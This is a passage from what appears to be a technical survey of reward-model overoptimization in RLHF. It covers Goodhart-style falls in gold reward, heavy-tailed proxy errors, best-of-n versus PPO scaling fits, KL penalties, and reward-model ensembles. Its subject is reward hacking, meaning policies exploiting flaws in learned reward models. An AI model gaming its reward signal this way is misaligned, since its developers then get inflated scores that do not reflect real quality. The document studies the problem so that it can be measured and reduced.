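Gold reward can also fall when the proxy omits something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an agent that optimizes an incomplete version of a person's utility function, and derive the conditions under which the harm can grow without limit. The features people value compete for resources, so when the agent can no longer improve the ones in the proxy without harming others, it takes resources from the omitted ones.

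Suppose a policy has 10 units of effort to divide between accuracy and polish, and true quality is √accuracy + √polish. The proxy rewards only polish. The policy starts with 2 units on each and wastes the other 6, for a quality of 2.8. Moving the wasted effort into polish raises quality to 4.2. After that, the policy can add polish only by taking effort from accuracy, and quality falls to 3.2 by the time all 10 units are on polish.

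True reward starts to fall when the slack runs out, meaning that one feature can no longer improve without making another worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes there is never any slack, so their result is less applicable to real systems, which often have some. They also show that, in theory, limiting the agent's impact or letting the person keep interacting with it can guarantee an improvement.

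*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) gives a geometric account of the same process. It represents a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. With a finite number of situations and actions, the possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides. A reward function is a direction through this shape, and a policy's average reward is how far its point lies in that direction.

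Optimizing a proxy reward is like following a compass that points north-east when the goal is to go north. On open ground, each step also takes the walker north. If the walker then reaches a fence that runs east and slightly south, following it still brings progress towards the north-east, so proxy reward continues to rise. But each step now leads a little further south, so true reward falls.

If the angle between proxy and true reward is less than 90 degrees, true reward rises until the path meets a boundary. It may keep rising along that boundary, but each new boundary brings another risk that it will fall. A smaller angle makes a fall less likely. In the three-response example, the path meets the boundary when the probability of the mediocre response is almost zero. The proxy reward can then rise only if probability moves from the best response to the worst.

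Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such falls are in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems, using randomly drawn reward functions. True reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, which shows that a flawed proxy often causes no fall, even under strong optimization. This rate can't be used to estimate the risk for language models, because their reward models are neither random nor independent of what people want.

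They also derive a rule for stopping training before true reward falls. Given an upper limit θ on the angle between proxy and true reward, training stops when the proxy gain per unit of movement drops below a threshold proportional to sin θ. The rule prevented every fall in their tests, but the average loss of achievable reward ranged from 10% to 44% across environments. It also requires a reliable estimate of θ. A better reward model would justify a smaller θ and therefore more optimization.

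### Errors with heavy tails

Even when the proxy's errors are independent of quality, gold reward can fall if the errors have a heavy tail, which makes very large errors common enough to matter. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns have heavy tails, unlike normal distributions.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares the two cases. When gold reward and an independent error both have light tails, and gold reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises average gold reward without limit. The Bayesian formula given earlier helps explain this for normal distributions. It multiplies each response's probability by e raised to (gold reward + error)/β, which splits into one factor for gold reward and one for the error. Because the two are independent, the error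 factor doesn't change average gold reward, and the gold reward factor can only increase it.

Heavy-tailed errors change this. Suppose that gold reward follows a standard normal distribution and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. A response can reach a proxy reward of 10 in several ways:

- The error alone exceeds 10, with a probability of 1 in 1,000.
- Gold reward and error each exceed 5, with a probability of about 2 in a billion.
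- Gold reward alone exceeds 10, with a probability below 1 in 10²³.

Almost every response that scores above 10 therefore does so because of a single large error and is otherwise ordinary. As selection becomes stricter, average gold reward first rises and then falls back to its starting level. Kwa and colleagues call this loss of all gains catastrophic Goodhart, but as long as the error is independent of gold reward, selecting for a high proxy reward cannot do worse on average than choosing at random.

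A KL penalty may not help in this case. In the same example, one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time gains more than 10 points of proxy reward on average and is only 0.15 nats from the starting policy. A policy that gives one response in 100,000 with an error above one million also gains more than 10 points on average, and is only about 0.0003 nats away. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed proxy, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence.

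They conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why training on flawed reward models has worked. However, training may not find such a policy even though one exists. Best-of-n would need around a billion samples to find one of the responses with an error above 1,000. Limited search could therefore protect a developer even when a small KL budget does not, which gives some support to the weakness explanation.

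El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that a high correlation ρ between proxy and goal gives little reassurance when errors have heavy tails. They estimate that selecting fewer than the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, this threshold is the top 14%, roughly the level of best-of-7. Safely choosing from the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, however, a very high proxy reward usually means a very good response.

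Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses written by a language model looked approximately normal, and scores for random text were mostly consistent with light tails. They then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so a stronger search might find worse errors.

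### Errors that depend on quality

If the tails of reward models are light, independent errors cannot explain the falls in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depended on gold reward. A policy selected for high error may trigger features of the reward model that go with bad answers. Kwa and colleagues also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

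When the proxy's error depends on gold reward, stronger selection can make average gold reward rise and then fall, even if the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, gold reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exactly right for responses with gold rewards below −1 or above 1. For mediocre responses in between, it adds a normal error with mean zero and variance 4. Average gold reward is 0.74 among responses with a proxy reward above 1, 0.57 above 2, and 0.32 above 4. It falls because mediocre responses with lucky errors are much more common than excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues give the eventual limit as zero, but with these numbers the average slowly recovers towards 1. It would rise without limit if the error were independent of gold reward.

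Some kinds of dependence do no such harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study gold reward and error that are jointly normal and correlated. If a is the variance of gold reward, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, average gold reward grows in proportion to proxy reward with slope

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 1, b = 1/3 and c = 0, the slope is 75%, as before. A covariance of 0.3 lowers it to 67%, and one of −0.3 raises it to 95%. Gold reward always rises if its variance is larger than the error's. If the error's variance is larger and the covariance is negative enough, the slope becomes negative and gold reward falls from the start. Because the relationship is a straight line in every case, correlated normal errors cannot explain a rise followed by a fall.

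Majka and El-Mhamdi name the outcomes by what eventually happens to the goal. In the benign case, the correlation between proxy and goal disappears among top-scoring responses, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak case, the goal stays below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. The table uses these names for several of the cases.

| Gold reward | Error | Average gold reward as selection gets stricter | Name |
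|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | Rises without limit | Benign |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off | Weak |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to its starting average | Weak |
| Exponential | Power law, largest for low gold reward | Falls towards its minimum of zero | Strong |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more broadly, for any case where proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top candidates, so they would also apply it to the third row. In the last row, a lighter tail makes gold reward fall faster, the opposite of what the independent cases suggest. This happens because large errors, though rarer, are more closely tied to very bad responses.

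The harm can also be unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error with mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but with a heavier tail where the goal is worse. Selecting for high proxy values then drives the average value of the goal towards minus infinity. Measuring only the error's mean and variance at each level of the goal would not reveal the problem.

### The information a safe proxy needs

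A safe proxy needs a minimum amount of information about what people want, according to a theorem by Marklund and colleagues. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer and harder to identify. The second is 1/p, where p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. If each outcome is possible in only one environment in a million, the proxy has to identify roughly a million safe outcomes so that one of them will be available.

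Whether the total is impractically large depends on the numbers assumed. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a value of about 0.01 from optimizing an arbitrary reward function, and p at one in a million, the formula gives 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues get impractical amounts because they assume that specifying even one outcome, such as the full history of a software system, takes terabytes.

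Even 2.3 million bits is more than a typical set of comparisons contains. A label that records which of two responses is better carries at most one bit, so 300,000 labels carry at most 300,000 bits. The rest would have to come from another source, most likely pretraining on human writing. In these terms, a good prior is information about what people value that the reward model had before it was trained on any comparisons.

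Even a poorly informed proxy can help under limited optimization, a result mentioned earlier that Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. It requires that some of the agent's default policies are better than others. It shows only that a suitable amount of optimization exists, so a developer would still have to find it.

### What the theory implies for weakness and priors

The weakness explanation's forecast holds only if the proxy's largest errors fall on bad responses or are so large that quality no longer matters. An imperfect proxy isn't enough, since optimizing a proxy with independent, light-tailed noise improves gold reward at any distance. *Take Goodhart Seriously* treats the worst outcome, in which further optimization works against the developer's intent, as the plausible default because the favourable cases need narrow conditions. But true reward fell in only a fifth of the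 simulations by Karwowski and colleagues, and the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails.

The same paper argues that no one can locate the breaking point in advance, and the theory supports this claim better. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires knowing how far the proxy reward's direction is from the true reward's. Aouad and colleagues' budget depends on how well comparisons carry over between prompts. Ordinary accuracy tests don't directly measure either of these.

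For the prior explanation, the posterior-mean result describes an ideal that real reward models may approach but will not reach. If larger reward models come closer to it, they should have a smaller calibrated gap at a given optimization distance than smaller models do, even when both are equally accurate on ordinary responses.

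## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning against reward models of different sizes

The main evidence that larger reward models can withstand more optimization comes from an experiment in which Gao and colleagues varied the reward model's size and kept almost everything else fixed.

### One policy and many reward models

Before any optimization, the researchers trained the policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters, to imitate human-written answers. A 6-billion-parameter gold model labeled the 90,000 training comparisons, and the proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. All the models used the architecture of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The prompts were the general instructions OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, an early assistant. The researchers also trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, but left these out because they did little better than chance and did not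 fit the trend.

The labels were less noisy than human labels because the response with the higher gold score was always marked as preferred. Gao and colleagues also tried sampling the labels according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier. They rescaled the proxy scores only after the experiments, so this could not affect which responses best-of-n picked.

Best-of-n needs many samples, but one large batch per prompt is enough to draw a whole curve of gold reward against n. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains the method, which picks the response with the highest proxy reward from every possible subset of n responses in the batch and averages their gold rewards. With a batch of four and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The response with the highest proxy reward is picked from three pairs, the second-highest from two and the third-highest from one, so their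 gold rewards get weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. This gives a steadier estimate than drawing subsets at random.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers used PPO with mostly default settings and no KL penalty. They caution that other settings might produce different trends.

### Two formulas for gold reward

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula described the average gain in gold reward, R, for each method:

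Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are estimated from the data separately for each method. In both formulas, α mainly sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards.

The researchers found these formulas by trial and error, but the term proportional to d has some theoretical support. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to d = √KL during training. It argues that, for small changes to the policy, reward and d both grow in proportion to the size of the change. The paper also speculates that this linear trend might be an upper limit.

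Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the earlier limit for a normal distribution, √2·d standard deviations, still applies if rewards under the starting policy have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The limit depends only on how the starting policy's responses score, so a better algorithm cannot beat it. Once an optimizer reaches the limit, it can gain more reward only by moving further from the starting policy.

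The downward bend has no comparable derivation. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues also tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), but that formula extrapolated much worse. Replacing log d with a power of d required an extra parameter, and the best fits used small powers, which behave much like a logarithm. The formula they chose has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to the starting policy.

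Proxy reward was harder to fit. In best-of-n it is almost linear in d, but it curves slightly, and a linear fit did not work well. Fitting the gold-reward formulas to proxy reward gave much lower values of β, and the predictions were too low at longer distances. The experiment therefore produced a good formula for gold reward but not for the gap between proxy and gold reward.

### Predicting the results for 60,000 samples

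Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted gold reward accurately.

The extrapolation was also fairly short, from d = 2.4 to 3.2, and many smooth curves that agree up to 2.4 would still be close at 3.2. The formula also predicts that gold reward eventually falls below its starting level and keeps falling without limit. With α = 1 and β = 0.20, it would return to its starting level at d = 5. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples to get there, so nobody can check this prediction by sampling.

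The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. In the 2023 conference version, Gao and colleagues explain that they chose it after seeing all the data. They then estimated α and β from the data at shorter distances and compared the resulting predictions with the data at longer distances. This tests whether the parameters extrapolate, but it doesn't independently test the formula, because they had already seen the longer-distance data when they chose it.

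### Where gold reward peaks

The turning point is where the slope of the gold-reward curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

d* = α/2β, with peak gold reward R(d*) = α²/4β

The caption of the paper's chart of predicted peak scores gives the formula α/2β, but that is the distance at which the peak occurs. The peak score is α²/4β. The difference matters when comparing reward models, because the two quantities are proportional only if α is the same for every model.

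For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with peak gold reward R(d*) = βd*

The table applies these formulas to some illustrative values, which do not come from the experiment. In every row α = 1.

| Method | β | Turning point (d) | KL at turning point (nats) | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 1.25 |
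| Best-of-n | 0.15 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 1.67 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 1.79 |

In best-of-n, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.15 raises the best n from about 1,400 to about 180,000, but most of the gain in gold reward doesn't require the extra samples. At n = 1,400, the lower β raises gold reward from 1.25 to 1.56. Increasing n to 180,000 adds only another 0.10 because the gold-reward curve is nearly flat around its peak.

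The turning point in reinforcement learning is more sensitive to β, because β appears inside an exponential. Lowering β from 0.50 to 0.40 nearly triples the KL divergence that the policy can reach before gold reward falls, so a small error in estimating β would cause a large error in the predicted turning point.

Even in best-of-n, noisy data can leave the turning point uncertain. Changing α from 1 to 0.95 and β from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the predicted gold reward by at most about 0.03 up to n = 1,000, but it doubles the n that maximizes gold reward, from about 1,400 to about 2,900. Predictions of peak gold reward are much more reliable, since the peak is 1.25 in both cases.

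### How reward-model size changes the curves

For both methods, β falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count, so each tenfold increase in size lowers β by about the same amount. This trend must eventually break, because otherwise β would reach zero and then become negative, and gold reward would never turn down. The data do not show where it breaks.

In best-of-n, α also changes smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit every proxy with the same α, so size affected only β. The fitted reinforcement-learning curves therefore all meet at d = 1, where log d is zero and gold reward equals α. Beyond that point, the effect of size grows with d. With the reinforcement-learning values in the table, gold reward at d = 3 is 1.35 for the higher β and 1.68 for the lower one. At d = 6, it is 0.62 for the higher β and 1.70 for the lower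 one.

This pattern partly fits both explanations of why imperfect objectives work. After a little optimization, a small reward model does about as well as a large one, which is consistent with the weak-optimizer explanation if the policy has not yet found the small model's flaws. After more optimization, the larger model has a clear advantage. Better priors would produce that advantage, but so would greater accuracy, and training reward models on more comparisons also reduced overoptimization.

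The benefit of size has also appeared in newer models trained with a different method. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* tested reward models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters that compare two stories and name the better one. The researchers repeatedly sampled pairs of stories from a policy, had a reward model choose between them, and trained the policy on those choices. A 32-billion-parameter gold model then rated the policies by comparing their stories. Larger reward models produced better policies when they answered without writing out their reasoning, even among reward models larger than the 4-billion-parameter policy. The benefit was less consistent when they reasoned first.

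Some of these policies also got worse with further training. With a 4-billion-parameter reward model that reasoned before judging, the policy's gold Elo rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. The study tracks quality over training steps and does not fit curves against KL, so it supports the general benefit of larger reward models but cannot confirm the trends in α and β.

### What α and β may measure

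Gao and colleagues suggest that α and β reflect different kinds of error. They link α to regressional error, in which optimization selects partly for noise. Proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, so they interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional error.

In the earlier noise model, however, rescaling the proxy removes this difference but none of the noise. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies in a similar way, so the difference in slopes partly depends on how well that rescaling worked.

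In this model, α is more informative on its own. A perfect proxy would give gold reward a slope of √2, or 1.41. The slope of 1.22 in the earlier example is 87% of that. This ratio equals the correlation between proxy and gold reward, but only when the rewards and errors are normally distributed.

Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal error, which comes from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, so they interpret the fall in β with size as a gain in robustness. The 2022 version of the paper includes this interpretation of β, but the 2023 conference version keeps only the interpretation of α.

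The account fits reinforcement learning better than best-of-n, which only chooses among the starting policy's own responses. The 90,000 training comparisons also paired responses from that policy. About 180 of those 180,000 responses should fall in the top thousandth by proxy reward, where best-of-1,000 usually picks from. For n = 60,000, the corresponding number is about three. The training data should therefore include a few responses like those that best-of-n selects. A lower β in best-of-n might then mean that a larger model learns more from a few examples, which is a narrower ability than coping with unfamiliar responses.

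Heavy-tailed errors can also make the curve rise and then fall, as described earlier, and Kwa and colleagues confirmed this by simulating best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples. The simulated proxy has the same error distribution everywhere, so the simulation has no equivalent of an unfamiliar response. Real reward models may have light-tailed errors, but the shape of the curve cannot establish whether they do. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that a rise followed by a fall is characteristic of a broad class of methods that select among samples, so a single peak is weak evidence for any particular kind of error.

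β can be positive even without an imperfect proxy. Suppose the proxy is perfect and gold reward is equally likely to take any value in a fixed range, with a variance of 1. Best-of-10 raises gold reward by 1.42 and best-of-1,000 raises it by 1.73, after which almost no further improvement is possible. The best-of-n formula can match both points with β = 0.39, but it then predicts a peak at about n = 250 followed by a decline, whereas gold reward in this example never falls. A fit to many values of n would reveal the mismatch, but some of the bend can still come from gold reward approaching its maximum.

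Real gold rewards may have a mild version of this property. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold rewards of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail on the low side. Very good responses are then rarer than in a normal distribution, and gains slow sooner. This could make β larger for every proxy, but it cannot explain why β falls as the proxy gets larger, because the policy and the gold model were the same for every proxy.

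The choice of gold model could explain part of that fall. In the conference version, Gao and colleagues warn that their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that it probably underestimates the true amount by more as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The largest proxy had the same architecture as the gold model and half as many parameters. If larger proxies share more of the gold model's mistakes, more of their errors go undetected and the measured β is too low. Larger reward models may still be more robust, but the experiment could overstate the difference.

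### Reinforcement learning uses more KL

Both methods can raise gold reward and then lower it, but reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in the process. In best-of-n, doubling the number of samples adds at most 0.7 nats of KL. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy left by the previous one. If the updates move the policy in roughly the same direction, KL grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of training roughly quadruples KL. Gao and colleagues saw approximately this pattern when they trained without a KL penalty.

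Some of the KL from RL training has no effect on reward. Suppose a policy begins 10% of its answers with "Sure" and training happens to raise this to 100%. The change adds 2.3 nats even if how an answer begins affects neither the proxy nor the gold reward. Best-of-n would not make this change, because it selects only by proxy reward.

The extra KL seems to come from the training algorithm rather than from the goal of maximizing reward within a KL limit. Mroueh proves that, when rewards are bounded, best-of-n comes close to the ideal policy for that goal as the KL limit grows. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) cites similar results. Aouad and colleagues approximated the ideal policy directly by giving more weight to sampled responses with higher proxy reward, as in the Bayesian formula described earlier. The same formula for peak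 gold reward fitted this method and best-of-n about equally well. PPO reaches its policies less directly, and without a KL penalty it isn't trained to keep KL low.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n. It could overoptimize too, but when stopped at the right time it reached a higher gold reward than best-of-n ever did. This complicates a simple version of the weakness explanation, in which an optimizer that can search further should always do worse against the same flawed proxy.

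That ranking may depend on the task. OpenAI reports that best-of-64 outperformed reinforcement learning in WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web. Best-of-64 is only about 3.2 nats from the starting policy by the usual formula. OpenAI suggests that best-of-64 may have done better partly because 64 attempts let it visit many more websites.

### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

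Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. Policies at the same KL distance from the initial policy had the same gold reward, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller distance, so its effect on gold reward was like that of stopping training early.

The penalty raised proxy reward at a given KL distance but did not measurably improve gold reward, so the additional proxy reward was all error. Because this widened the proxy–gold gap, the researchers set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. They warn that the finding may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

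PPO itself also discourages large steps away from a recent version of the policy. This made KL grow much more slowly, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did. Gao and colleagues say they do not know why.

Later sources disagree about the KL penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, which contradicts the result of Gao and colleagues. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO did much better with KL regularization than without it when trained on an ordinary proxy. However, the unpenalized policy finished with a high KL divergence, and it might have done well if training had stopped earlier. With a reward model designed not to overestimate unfamiliar responses, the policy did better without the penalty.

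*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a last resort because it limits the damage from a flawed proxy but does not correct it. In terms of the two explanations, a penalty that only stops training early keeps the search weak and leaves the reward model as exploitable as before.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers of some recent language models omit the penalty on tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer, as in mathematics. They warn that omitting it is riskier with a learned reward model. They also found that resetting the penalty's reference point during training improved summaries and produced policies on which the reward model was more accurate. This suggests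 that, at least in some settings, the path a policy takes during training can matter as well as how far it moves from its starting point.

### Optimization distance as a measure of pressure

These results explain the earlier warning against comparing d across methods. A reinforcement-learning policy with a turning point at d = 4 has not necessarily withstood more optimization pressure than a best-of-n policy with a turning point at d = 3, because more of its movement may have been irrelevant to reward.

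Policies at equal KL distances can also behave very differently. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reports large variation in response length that did not show up in estimated KL. The estimates themselves can be poor, since KL depends on the probabilities of a vast number of possible responses and researchers can sample only a few.

Another measure of divergence would not necessarily help. Mroueh gives best-of-n formulas for several. Total variation, which runs from 0 to 1, is already about 0.99 at n = 1,000, so it can barely increase with further optimization. The chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative changes in probability, rises from about 500 at n = 1,000 to about 30,000 at n = 60,000, while KL rises only from 6 to 10 nats. None of these measures reflects whether a change in the policy affects reward.

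Measuring optimization by proxy reward brought the results of best-of-n and reinforcement learning closer together, but it works poorly for comparing reward models of different sizes. Each model has its own errors, so reaching the same proxy reward may take very different amounts of search. Comparing reward models at the same n in best-of-n, as suggested earlier, avoids this problem.

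## Does reward-model size help through a better prior?

The fitted curves show that larger reward models delay overoptimization, but not why. A larger model might learn more from the same comparisons. The delay might come entirely from more accurate preference predictions. The larger model might resemble the gold model so closely that the two make the same mistakes, which then go unnoticed. Or it might generalize better to responses unlike those in its training data.

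Better generalization best fits the term "better prior", because the comparisons contain little information about unfamiliar responses, and the scores for those responses depend mostly on the model's existing biases. Learning more from the same data counts as a better prior if the model was already biased towards the right rule, but not if it can just represent a more complicated one. Accuracy is not itself a prior, because developers can also raise it by collecting more comparisons. Resemblance to the gold model is a kind of prior, but it helps only in an experiment where the gold model is the judge.

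### Learning more from the same comparisons

Size can partly replace data. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic researchers trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on people's choices between chatbot answers. When they used only the comparisons about helpfulness, a simple formula roughly fitted the models' accuracy:

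accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. By this formula, a model ten times as large needs about a third as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy. But matching the effect of ten times as many comparisons takes about 140 times as many parameters. The researchers could not find a similarly simple rule for a summarization dataset, where behaviour changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters.

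If a larger reward model needs less data because it already favours good answers, it should pull ahead after very few comparisons. Gao and colleagues did not find this head start. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did little better than chance at every size, and the larger ones did not pass this threshold substantially earlier. Beyond it, every model improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. They warn that the lack of a head start contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be a quirk of this setup.

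They also checked whether the small datasets had given the models too few training steps. Four passes over the same comparisons gave exactly the same gold reward after optimization as one pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better. The models therefore needed information that repeating the same comparisons could not provide. This also makes it less likely that larger reward models do better merely by fitting their training comparisons more closely.

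Faster improvement beyond the threshold could still come from capacity. The Anthropic researchers trained reward models on a mixture of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, two goals that often conflict. A model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the smallest model but by only 1.5% for the largest. Large models seem to have enough capacity to learn both goals without sacrificing one for the other, as small models must. This advantage doesn't require a tendency towards good answers before training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also lists limited capacity as one reason reward models lose information about what people value.

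### Accuracy on ordinary comparisons

Gao and colleagues hypothesized that reward models with equal validation loss (loss on held-out comparisons) are equally robust. To test this, they trained reward models with many combinations of size and data and compared validation loss with gold reward at n = 1,000. They describe the results as weak evidence for the hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds, a small model trained on plenty of data is as safe to optimize against as a large model trained on little, provided they have the same validation loss.

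This may not extend to much stronger optimization. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to one strange kind of bad answer, which the policy writes once in 1,000 times. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the model scores these answers 5 points above the better ones, they add about 0.01 to the validation loss, which is 0.69 for pure guessing. Yet best-of-1,000 returns the strange answer 63% of the time. A test at n = 1,000 can catch a flaw this common but will usually miss one that appears once in a million responses.

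Average accuracy also overstates how well reward models compare the best responses. The Anthropic researchers found that their reward models became less accurate when both responses in a pair had high scores. An optimized policy mostly writes high-scoring responses.

Video generation provides a more direct counterexample. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to predict whether people would pass or fail AI-generated videos for problems such as deformed bodies and impossible motion. Two models had almost the same accuracy, 78.5% and 78.3%, and differed only in an extra loss term that pushed one of them towards plain pass-or-fail classification. When Lian and colleagues used each to train the same video generator, the generator's motion-quality score rose from −0.10 to 0.33 with the first reward model but only to 0.12 with the second. That score comes from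 another reward model, so it is an imperfect measure, but an automatic benchmark of how realistic people look in the videos gave the same ranking.

Since Lian and colleagues started both reward models from the same pretrained model, neither size nor pretraining explains the difference. They attribute it to the second model's compressed scores, which separated good videos from bad ones but gave less guidance about which good videos were better. Equally accurate reward models can therefore produce different results, at least when their training methods differ. Accuracy could still predict results well among reward models trained the same way, which is the case Gao and colleagues tested.

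### Different pretraining at the same size

The clearest test of a prior is to vary pretraining while holding model size fixed. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text they saw. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human comparisons, using a different seed each time, which produced 25 reward models of each size.

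On summarization, the 25 models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation below 1 percentage point. They differed much more once the researchers optimized against them. In best-of-64, the researchers used one reward model to pick a summary and the others to score it. The gain over a random summary was always largest under the model used to pick. The table shows how much of that gain was missing from the other models' scores.

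| Size | Models from the same pretraining run | Models from other pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 6% | 20% |
| 770 million | 8% | 26% |
| 3 billion | 11% | 24% |

The pretraining run therefore had a strong effect on which summaries a reward model overrated, even though the runs used the same architecture and the same kind of text. If larger models were converging on one correct prior, the missing share should shrink with size. It did not shrink on summarization, and it fell only from 22% to 19% on a chatbot task.

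This kind of disagreement shows that the comparisons leave many of a reward model's choices undetermined and that pretraining determines some of them. It doesn't prove that one run produced a better prior than another, because two reward models can choose different summaries that are equally good. The result is therefore compatible with the hypothesis that equal loss gives equal robustness.

### Averaging over several pretraining runs

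Eisenstein and colleagues also combined reward models into ensembles of five, scoring each response by, for example, the average of the five scores. The table shows results for chatbot policies they trained with PPO, using either a single reward model or an ensemble. They scored the policies with a larger T5 reward model as a stand-in for a gold model. A weaker KL penalty allows more optimization.

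| KL penalty | One 220M model | Five 220M models, different pretraining | One 770M model | One 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.48 | 1.59 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 2.02 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.22 | 1.51 | 2.32 |
| 0.01 | not run | not run | not run | 2.25 |

Reward-model size matters little under the strongest penalty and a great deal under the weaker ones, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. The best penalty is weaker for larger reward models, falling from 0.1 for one 220-million-parameter model to 0.05 for the 770-million one and 0.025 for the 3-billion one.

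An ensemble of five small models from different pretraining runs did almost as well as one 770-million-parameter model, and both scored highest at a penalty of 0.05. Some of this comes from averaging alone, since an ensemble of five small models from a single pretraining run also peaked at that penalty. But at a penalty of 0.025, the single-pretraining ensemble's score fell to 0.04, while the ensemble with varied pretraining still scored 1.22. Varying the pretraining thus protected against errors that remained when only the fine-tuning varied.

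This resembles the ideal reward model described earlier, which averages over all the gold rewards that could be true. Five pretraining runs are only a crude sample, but when they disagree about a strange response, its average score falls. A larger model might similarly gain robustness by relying less on the chance features of one pretraining run. But the missing shares on summarization count against this idea, since larger models still disagreed about as much as smaller ones.

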